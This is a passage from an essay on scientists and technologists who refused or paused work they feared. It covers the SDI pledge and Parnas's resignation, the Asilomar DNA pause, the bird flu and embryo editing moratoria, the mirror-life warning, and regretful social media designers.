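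Some scientists certainly gave up funding. Science for the People describes Probstein, an MIT missile expert who was reluctant to turn down SDI funding because other money was scarce, but did so anyway. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had worked on optical computing for 20 years with Air Force support. When the military became strongly interested in the field, he concentrated on medical imaging instead. He gave up more than the pledge required, since he could have refused only SDI money and kept the Air Force's.

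Signing also carried some risk, even for people who would never have applied to SDI. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed the programme, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The following year Donald Hicks, the Pentagon official in charge of research contracts, said professors were free to speak out but he was "also free not to give the money". His department called the remark hypothetical. A physicist who depended on other military grants could reasonably have worried about signing, so a signature is a somewhat better signal than a remorseful interview.

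Employees of government and industrial laboratories had far more to lose than professors. Their managers decided which projects they worked on, so promising to refuse SDI work could have meant promising to resign, a choice some Google staff would later face over military AI. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, and his colleagues therefore wrote an open letter that asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research but did not promise to refuse any work. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* reported in June 1986 that more than 1,600 scientists had signed the letter, many of them working on SDI. The signatories shared many of the professors' doubts.

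### Did the pledge slow university research?

The spending figures suggest that the pledge did not keep SDI money out of universities. Science for the People reports that universities received $24 million from SDI in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 dollars. Funding grew more than fivefold as the pledge spread, then fell by about a quarter, but the figures don't show that the pledge caused the fall. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reported in 1986 that the military's share of physics funding was growing even as more physicists signed.

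Researchers could take the money without believing in the shield. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell electrical engineer who saw SDI as a way to fund his work on growing semiconductor crystals. Enough researchers like him took the money for the programme to spend its university budget, as the replacement argument predicts.

The quality of the research may have suffered. Science for the People reports that James Ionson, who ran the university office, had set out to recruit "the most brilliant minds in our country". After many of them refused, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. In October 1987 an SDI spokesman said that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact", but he would not discuss whether it had left the programme with less capable people. But in 1986 General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, had admitted that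 the signature campaign was having "a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side.

Even a complete academic boycott would have left most of SDI intact. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on it over five years, and most of the work took place in companies and government laboratories. The organizers knew this and hoped mainly to deny the programme the endorsement of respected scientists, so the pledge was also policy advocacy.

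### A random sample of physicists

To find out what physicists in general thought, and not only those keen enough to sign a petition, the Union of Concerned Scientists hired the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates. Its interviewers spent about 25 minutes on the telephone with each of 549 physicists, chosen at random from the APS directory. Physics Today published the results in June 1986:

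| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the United States deploy it? | 62% | 23% |
| Should it test SDI systems? | 49% | 43% |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 21% | 77% |

Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the programme, so the wording of the questions deserves some suspicion, but activists could not volunteer for the sample. The results also contradict a spokesman for about 100 scientists who publicly supported SDI, who said that the vast majority of their profession was "either pro or neutral" (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, The Christian Science Monitor).

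The bottom row of the table shows that more than three-quarters of the physicists favoured basic research on SDI, whereas the signers had promised to refuse SDI money even for that. The difference is probably partly because the APS directory included many physicists outside leading universities, who may have been less hostile to the programme. A physicist could also think the research worth doing but not want to be associated with it. The 57% support for the pledge in the top departments does not mean that 57% of American physicists would have refused the money. The published questions were about policy, so they cannot show how many would have.

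A second poll shows how much self-selection can distort a result. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States. He began his letter by calling SDI "doomed to failure" and said he would use the answers to lobby Congress. Only 36% replied, and they opposed the programme by 461 to 20, or about 23 to 1. Hart's random sample opposed it by less than 2 to 1. Academy members are not typical physicists, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to reply.

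### Peter Hagelstein leaves Livermore

The pledge was mostly for people outside the missile-defence programme, whereas Peter Hagelstein was at its centre. He had no wish to build weapons when he joined the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, as a 20-year-old student. He hoped to invent an X-ray laser for medical and biological research, but his theoretical work led to the design of an X-ray laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, an idea that helped to inspire Reagan's speech.

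In September 1986 Hagelstein, then 32, resigned to take a non-military post at MIT. He declined to give his reasons, and people who knew him offered differing explanations in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986). Colleagues at MIT said that weapons work had troubled him, that he disliked Livermore's management and that he wanted to return to a university. One of them, Richard Adler, thought Hagelstein had overcome his misgivings about weapons. Steve Maxon, a physicist at Livermore, doubted that morality had much to do with the decision.

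Hagelstein clearly showed restraint, since he stopped working on the weapon and changed his research. But he belongs among those who acted without having publicly expressed remorse.

His departure is also a partial exception to the replacement argument. George Chapline, the X-ray laser programme's principal scientist, said, "You don't replace a Peter Hagelstein." The programme continued without him, but losing one exceptional theorist may have hurt it more than hundreds of pledges signed by people it would never have hired.

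### David Parnas and the software that nobody could test

In May 1985 the Pentagon invited the computer scientist David Parnas to join a panel on the computing that SDI would need. Members received $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and explained his reasons in eight short essays, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Parnas argued that software becomes reliable only after people test it under realistic conditions and correct the errors they find. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack. The programmers would also have to write instructions for telling warheads from decoys without knowing what either would look like, since an enemy could change them on the day of the attack. The battle would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Even if the system worked, the United States could never have good reason to trust it.

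David Parnas insisted that his objection to SDI was a technical judgement. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft and had not previously objected to defence research. But the judgement created a moral problem for him, because he thought the public was being misled and he did not want to take part. He accepted that others could replace him and that his resignation would not stop SDI, but pointed out that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not work refused to join.

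By January 1987, Parnas's objections had widened. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out. To his surprise he had not, but he no longer wanted any from the American military, and he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country.

Technical doubt did not always lead scientists to resign. Parnas had often heard scientists defend the programme as good for their laboratories even though they knew that Reagan's shield was unrealistic. Richard Ruquist, a physicist at the defence contractor Sparta, calculated in the summer of 1986 that any shield would be easy to attack. He felt that continuing to work on the programme was "somewhat dishonest", but he stayed because he expected it to lead only to decades of harmless research. According to Science for the People, he left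 in 1987, after the Secretary of Defense announced plans to deploy an early version that Ruquist considered dangerous.

Most physicists' objections to SDI seem to have been partly technical too. The Harvard physicist Sheldon Glashow told Physics Today that the idea of a foolproof shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their moral sensibilities. In Hart's survey, more physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. If people refuse to work on a weapon because they think it will fail, there is little reason to expect them to refuse to work on one that would succeed. In 1951, a better design for the hydrogen bomb had considerably weakened opposition to it.

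### Did the boycott infringe academic freedom?

Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, shared the signers' worries about SDI but disliked their method. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he objected to scientists pressing their colleagues over which research to do and whose money to take. Academics depend on one another's judgement for their careers, and he thought they should judge the quality of the work, not the justice of the cause.

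Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that political pressure was already shaping research through the government's funding decisions. This is a fair point, but it does not fully answer Ruina, because a young physicist in a department where most of the senior professors had signed might still have found it hard to refuse to sign.

The objection applies much more strongly to a ban than to a voluntary pledge. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell wanted to bar the research from campus but later dropped the proposal. The university's vice-president for research believed they had realized that judging projects on political and moral grounds would be unworkable and set a dangerous precedent. At Tufts University, a large majority of the faculty voted that nobody should do SDI research there, but the vote was not binding and the administration declined to enforce it.

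If Ruina was right about peer pressure, some people signed more to get along with colleagues than out of conviction. The same pressure would have made the promise harder to break.

### What cut the programme back

Congress had begun to restrain SDI while Reagan was still in office, and tried to cut $2 billion from his $5.7 billion request for 1988. An APS study in April 1987 concluded that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he could not say how much of the change in mood was due to the boycott, but that with so many warnings from scientists, it "all adds up".

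The end of the Cold War then removed the threat that had justified a shield against thousands of Soviet warheads. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed SDI and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. Research on defending the United States itself continued on a smaller scale. By then Wright and Gronlund had given up conventional physics careers to work full-time on arms control, and in 1999 they were still arguing against missile defence.

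## Why have biologists halted their own experiments?

Most of the physicists who vowed to refuse missile-defence money had never worked on missile defence. Biologists have sometimes gone further and halted experiments they were doing or about to start. In the four best-known episodes, scientists called for a halt before the work had hurt anybody.

| Work | Who called for a halt | What stopped | How long | What held people to it | What ended it |
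|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining DNA from different species | Paul Berg and ten colleagues | Two types of experiment | Seven months, 1974–75 | Pressure from colleagues | Agreement on safety rules |
| Making bird flu more contagious | 39 flu researchers, after outsiders protested | Experiments to help the virus spread between mammals | A year, 2012–13 | Their own promise | New safety rules in some countries |
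| Editing human embryos | Jennifer Doudna and other scientists | Attempts to produce babies from edited embryos | About three years, from 2015 | Professional disapproval, and the law in some countries | He Jiankui ignored it |
| Building mirror-image bacteria | 38 scientists | Work towards a living mirror cell | Since about 2023 | Funders, including the US government since 2026 | Still in force |

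Some years before the first of these, three Harvard scientists tried to warn the public about their own discovery, and one of them gave up research.

### One gene and three careers

In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith, a professor at Harvard Medical School, James Shapiro, a postdoctoral researcher there, and Lawrence Eron, a medical student, isolated a single gene from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to the school, nobody had done this with any living organism before. They announced the result at a press conference. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Team Isolates the Gene* (1969) reported Eron's statement that they had done so only "to emphasize its negative aspects". They feared that their technique would hasten human genetic engineering. Eron also said that they had done the experiment for scientific reasons and that it had been fun.

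Shapiro soon left the laboratory to become a full-time political activist. The Harvard Crimson's *Top Geneticist Becomes Full-Time Radical* describes his plan to help tenants in the Roxbury district of Boston, whose homes stood in the way of a new hospital complex. He did not intend to return to research until American institutions had changed significantly.

The other two shared Shapiro's politics and his worries about the discovery, but they stayed. Eron had said that the consequences of their work seemed "frightening rather than beneficial". Their feelings about the gene therefore don't explain why only Shapiro left, but his other reasons may. He had been unhappy about science for a long time, partly because of the institutions he worked for, and said that he "felt shut out from other human beings".

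His resignation got most of the attention. *Heroes of Our Time*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, complained that it had given the press "a hero to play with" alongside the talk of a "genetic bomb". James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, later wrote that Shapiro and Beckwith had seemed "more ashamed than pleased" with their neat science. In an essay quoted in The Nation's *Against the Genetic Grain*, he attributed their "self-denunciations" to left-wing fears about where genetics might lead.

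Shapiro returned to science within a few years. He taught genetics in Havana and then, in 1973, joined the University of Chicago, where he studied bacteria for decades. American institutions had not changed as he had hoped. Beckwith, who never left science, combined his research with campaigns against the misuse of genetics. Over his whole career, he arguably did at least as much about his doubts as Shapiro did.

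### Berg postpones an experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to carry genes into cells. Berg's student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 DNA to DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*, and then put the combined DNA into the bacteria.

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about Berg's plan and telephoned him to urge him not to go ahead. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped bacterium might carry tumour genes into people. The Center for Genetics and Society recounts that Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb. Scientists of his generation had learned from the physicists' regrets to ask what their own work might do.

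Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment. He gave up only the last step, and his laboratory still joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube, which posed little risk because nothing was growing. That work earned him a share of the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Mertz had to find another project. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis discovered that an enzyme leaves cut DNA with "sticky" ends, which readily join to other DNA cut the same way. This made it far easier to combine DNA from different species. Berg's restraint had stopped one risky experiment, but his student's discovery helped make hundreds of similar ones feasible for other laboratories.

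### The letter and the pause

By 1974 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown how to copy foreign genes inside bacteria, and many laboratories wanted to try. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in April he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the group's open letter, published in *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to "join us in agreeing not to initiate" two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

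The eleven signers who asked for the pause included Boyer, Cohen and Davis, who were best placed to do the experiments and were giving up a head start by waiting.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. This is hard to verify because nobody was inspecting laboratories, though no well-known violation has come to light. Private doubts had started the pause, but if everyone did observe it, those doubts did not determine who took part. The scientists who resented the pause and those who had asked for it all stopped, so the lift was exactly 1.

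The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments was easy to join because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and scientists who stopped did not fall behind their rivals. It also covered only some experiments, and the letter proposing it promised a conference within months. Physicists had tried something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use it. That effort failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

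The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Time counted 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters. Some participants, including Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without new rules. The lawyers pointed out that a laboratory could face ruinous claims if someone fell ill, which helped to focus the participants' attention.

The organizers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out a compromise under which most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories that kept air from flowing out, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

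In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. Researchers who broke them risked losing their grants. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most said they would follow them.

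### Did Asilomar protect the public or the scientists?

The organizers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, the prospect that had frightened Beckwith and Shapiro. Almost all the decision-makers were scientists who wanted to get back to work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

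Scientists probably accepted a short pause and some rules of their own partly to keep others from imposing stricter ones, since many biologists lobbied against the bills that Congress considered in 1977. But a scientist can want both safety and independence, and at Asilomar both were reasons to accept the pause and the rules. Outsiders soon intervened anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of residents reviewed them.

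Others objected that the danger had never existed. NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In the half-century since the letter, nobody has traced an illness to the kinds of bacteria that worried its signers. Watson came to think that signing had been a mistake. Berg was less sure, saying in a March 1977 television interview quoted in the magazine Distillations that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

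Scientists in 1974 could not have known that the risk was small, and they learned this partly by working under the precautions. The pause itself delayed research by only seven months. The guidelines were more of a burden, and biologists who spent years filling in forms about harmless bacteria had reason to be annoyed. Watson's later regret shows that people can feel remorse about restraint as well as about a lack of it.

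### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1, a strain of bird flu, so that it spread between ferrets through coughs and sneezes. Scientists use ferrets as a stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know which mutations would let it spread between people, so that health officials could watch for them in nature.

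According to NPR's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013), critics warned that the new viruses might escape and start a deadly pandemic. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the two teams to leave key details out of their papers but later changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012.

That January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. The researchers called the work important and wanted time to explain its benefits to the public, but they never said that the experiments had been wrong. Kawaoka still defended the research when the pause ended. He argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* that flu mutates so easily that the risk already existed in nature, and that "not doing the research is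 really putting us in danger".

The researchers who stopped their experiments had voiced little unease about the virus, and the outside critics who feared it most had no experiments to stop. In the invented firm of engineers, Fouchier and Kawaoka would count among those who showed restraint without having expressed remorse. A cynic would add that a 60-day pause was an easy way to head off a ban. Collins, who led NIH, and Fauci, who led the NIH infectious disease institute that had paid for both experiments, took a kinder view and applauded the spirit in which the researchers had acted.

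*Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reported that on 23 January 2013 the researchers said in a letter endorsed by 40 of the participants that work should resume in countries that had dealt with the safety issues. The United States was still writing its rules for funding such studies, so Kawaoka had to wait while Fouchier could restart some of his work in the Netherlands, even though both had made and ended the same promise.

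### From promises to funding rules

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make flu or the viruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or contagious. Such experiments are one kind of *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. NIH resumed funding in December 2017 and added an extra review for such proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The funding halt lasted three times as long as the researchers' own pause.

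A broader set of rules was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Donald Trump pre-empted them with an executive order that demanded tougher restrictions within months. In September, Reason (2025) noted that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

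The replacement finally came in July 2026. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two criteria decide whether research counts as dangerous:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct one.
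- It could have serious consequences for society, such as the uncontrolled spread of a disease.

The ferret experiments would almost certainly meet both. A single review body will examine any proposal that might meet them to make sure it does not. Researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and those who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. NIH had already suspended some projects in June 2025, and Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that these remain suspended until the agencies work out how to apply the policy.

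Scientists disagree about whether the ban makes anyone safer. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the research it prohibits can significantly endanger American lives. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak, which is similar to Kawaoka's earlier argument.

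The ban covers only federal money, which leaves a large gap. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. Even so, the ban applies to researchers who see nothing wrong with their experiments, and an appeal to conscience could not stop them.

### Editing human embryos

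Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped invent CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. She and Emmanuelle Charpentier described it in 2012, and other scientists soon used it to change genes in animals. If used on a human embryo, it could make changes that the resulting child would pass on to later generations.

Doudna has described losing sleep over this. In *A Crack in Creation*, her 2017 book with Samuel Sternberg, she recounts a dream in which Adolf Hitler, with the face of a pig, asked her to explain the technology. In January 2015 she held a meeting in California's Napa Valley, modelled partly on Asilomar. Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, attended. That March the three and 15 others published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt to produce children from edited embryos while scientists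 and the public discussed the matter.

Other groups also called for restraint that year. A week earlier, another group of scientists had asked researchers in *Nature* not to alter human embryos, even in the laboratory. In October, a panel of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, called for a halt to editing that could change inherited traits (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). In December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with births involving such editing until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

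The restraint that most scientists had agreed on applied only to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and laboratory research continued throughout. A Chinese team published the first experiments on editing human embryos in April 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies, and British regulators licensed similar work the following year.

Doudna had never edited human embryos, so her own work did not have to change. She continued developing CRISPR, mainly for edits that patients would not pass on to their children, and co-founded several companies. Her unease led her to advocate for policy rather than restrict her own research. This is not a criticism of her, because the only work she could have stopped was on a tool that now treats sickle-cell disease.

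He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had attended one of these discussions at Berkeley in 2017. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Established methods could have prevented the parents from passing on the virus, and He could not be sure what other changes he had made to the girls' DNA. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

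The 2015 calls for restraint did not stop He Jiankui, and the only real penalty came from the state, after the children were born. But no other births of gene-edited children are publicly known from that period, although many fertility clinics had the necessary skills. Some doctors probably held back because of the law or the technical risks. Since 2015, for example, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for trials of embryo editing.

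After the births, Charpentier, Berg and others proposed a formal moratorium in *Nature* in 2019. Doudna did not sign it because she preferred strict regulation to a ban of uncertain length. He Jiankui told *The Guardian* in 2023 that he had acted too quickly. The same year he proposed new experiments on embryos, this time to protect people against Alzheimer's disease. Returning to the work was consistent with his regret, which was about its pace.

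By 2025 private companies were openly pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company with about $30 million, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, both aim to use it to prevent inherited disease and say they will do safety research first. Lucas Harrington, who co-founded Preventive, had trained in Doudna's laboratory. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. A company can ignore such a request if it finds private investors and a country that allows the work.

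### A second tree of life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. Its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are nearly all left-handed, and its sugars are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution cannot reverse every molecule at once.

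Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, used to want to build a mirror cell. She told Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times that success would have meant creating "a second tree of life". Mirror bacteria might also be useful for producing large quantities of mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a grant to design and build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million and reports that some of its recipients later changed their minds.

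Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go largely undetected in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would also fail. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it might spread without limit.

Outsiders prompted the change of mind, as Pollack had with Berg. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with threats to humanity, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt took his concerns to the foundation's biosecurity experts. Adamala's doubts grew as she and her colleagues discussed their project with biosecurity experts, according to a USA Today article excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous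 'Mirror Life' Research*. She told Ornes that she wished they had realized the danger over coffee "one sunny afternoon", but that it had not happened like that. She changed direction in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

In December 2024 she and 37 others, from nine countries, published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones designed to die outside the laboratory, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The signers included Michael Kay, a biochemist who had also hoped to help create mirror life, and George Church, a geneticist who had long discussed how to do it.

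### What did the mirror-life scientists give up?

Adamala is one of the clearest cases in this history of a scientist showing restraint by changing research direction. She had the skills and had begun the work, but she stopped before anyone forced her to.

Her sacrifice was real but limited. A grant awarded in 2019 was probably near its end by 2023, though she could have applied for another. She also might not have reached her goal before retiring, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organization RAND (2026), estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years.

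Adamala also kept working in most of her field. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in *The Scientist*, she and Glass were still enthusiastic about synthetic biology. In 2025 the Sloan Foundation granted $551,442 for a network, with Adamala as the lead investigator, in which more than 100 scientists work on building ordinary cells from scratch (Sloan Foundation, 2025). This is consistent with her warning, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, points out that research on mirror-image molecules and research on ordinary synthetic cells could together make a mirror cell possible. By continuing to work on synthetic cells, she may still make it somewhat easier for someone else to build a mirror cell, much as Mertz's discovery helped other people to combine DNA.

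Scientists who work on parts of a mirror cell face a harder choice. The most important part is the ribosome, which assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would make long mirror proteins far easier to produce, which would help drug research but also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Scientists have been trying to make one since 2016. WHO reports that some researchers think nobody should, but there is no general agreement. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, warn that some scientists may have "vested interests" in where the limits on research are set. Nearly everyone can easily promise not to make a whole mirror bacterium. Because giving up the ribosome would end some people's current projects, it would be much better evidence that fear changes what scientists do.

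### How solid is the consensus?

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated or that bans are premature. Marshall (2025), in *The story of mirror life*, asks whether mirror organisms would be as dangerous as the warning claimed. The immune system may recognize some mirror molecules. A mirror bacterium would also struggle to feed on ordinary sugars and proteins, which have the wrong handedness. The signers reply that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light and carbon dioxide. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism.

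The case for stopping work on mirror bacteria holds even without certainty about the danger, because so little would be lost. WHO notes that chemists can already make mirror molecules without the bacteria, and might be able to make enough for medical needs. Giving up recombinant DNA research would have meant losing more, since bacteria with human genes soon produced insulin and many other drugs.

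Some of the documents supporting the warning share authors with it, so counting them somewhat overstates its independent support. David Relman, who signed the warning in *Science*, also co-wrote the article by Cuéllar and colleagues, and Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, co-wrote the RAND guide. More independent support comes from the German government's biological safety committee, which examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.

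Funders and governments have acted on mirror life unusually early. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating it or have told grant holders to avoid enabling it. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium the same year. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear "red lines" and a global forum to set them. The American policy of July 2026 went further. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it.

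None of this binds private laboratories or other countries. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort and $500 million to $1 billion might bring mirror bacteria closer, and they note that researchers rejected by one funder may find another. For now, neither they nor Ireland know of any group trying to make a mirror organism.

### Acting on fear

Hardly any of these scientists expressed remorse in the strict sense. Berg postponed an experiment that had harmed nobody, and Adamala stopped working toward an organism that nobody had yet made. Beckwith, Shapiro and Eron came closest, because they had finished the work that troubled them, but they too worried about what others might do with it.

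The biologists' fear was more useful than guilt because it came while there was still something to stop. When Oppenheimer talked to Truman about blood on his hands, the bombs had already fallen. But early fear was not enough at the Chicago laboratory in 1945, where the members of the Franck committee foresaw an arms race and kept working. Their country was at war, the army was in charge, and the weapon was nearly finished. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, had to wait only a few months for a conference and had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime.

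The organizers of the 2023 call to pause the training of powerful AI systems cited embryo editing and gain-of-function research as precedents. In both fields, the voluntary promises covered a narrow kind of work. People who had not made them instead faced prison for embryo editing or the loss of grants for gain-of-function research.

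## What did the makers of social media do after voicing regret?

The biologists who called for a pause could usually stop the work themselves or ask close colleagues to. Designers who regret a social media feature have rarely had that chance, because most of them voiced regret years after leaving the company that owned it.

### Eleven makers

Each person in this table worked on a feature or for a company, criticized it in public, and left some record of what they did next. Journalists and film-makers return to them often. Several appear in *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (Lewis, 2017), a Guardian article about technology workers who had turned against their own products.

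| Maker | Public statement | Had they left? | What they did | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sean Parker, first president of Facebook | November 2017 | Yes, in 2005 | Nothing | None |
| Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's head of user growth | November 2017 | Yes, in 2011 | Nothing, and softened his words | A public rebuke |
| Justin Rosenstein, Facebook's "like" button | October 2017 | Yes | Nothing, beyond limiting his own use | None |
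| Leah Pearlman, the same button | October 2017 | Yes | Unclear; she was already an illustrator | None |
| Loren Brichter, pull-to-refresh | October 2017 | Yes | Unclear; he had set design aside to build a house | Perhaps some income |
| Aza Raskin, infinite scroll | July 2018 | He never worked for the big networks | Policy advocacy | None |
| Chris Wetherell, Twitter's retweet button | July 2019 | Yes | Nothing known | None |
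| Tristan Harris, Google product manager | 2013 inside Google, 2016 in public | Yes, in 2015 | Internal objection, resignation, then policy advocacy | A job at Google |
| Brian Acton, co-founder of WhatsApp | March and September 2018 | Yes, in 2017 | Resignation, then funding a rival service | About $850 million in shares |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook product manager | October 2021 | Yes, in May 2021 | Resignation, disclosure of documents, policy advocacy | Her job, and legal risk |
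| Arturo Béjar, Facebook safety engineer | November 2023 | Yes, in 2021 | Internal objection, then policy advocacy | None |

Not all of them strictly expressed remorse. Parker mostly expressed fear about what Facebook was "doing to our children's brains", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Facebook Is ‘Ripping Apart’ Society, Former Executive Warns*. Haugen had worked to counter misinformation and Béjar to protect users, so both were exposing other people's decisions more than confessing to their own.

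Three of the eleven (Harris, Acton and Haugen) left a company they objected to, but 27% is not a reliable estimate of how many regretful makers resign. Haugen is famous because she copied documents and Acton because he gave up a fortune, and neither would be in the table if they had left quietly. The Irish Times' *‘It’s time to move on’* (2025) describes a steady increase in private messages from uneasy technology workers who wanted to talk about leaving, but nobody is counting these workers.

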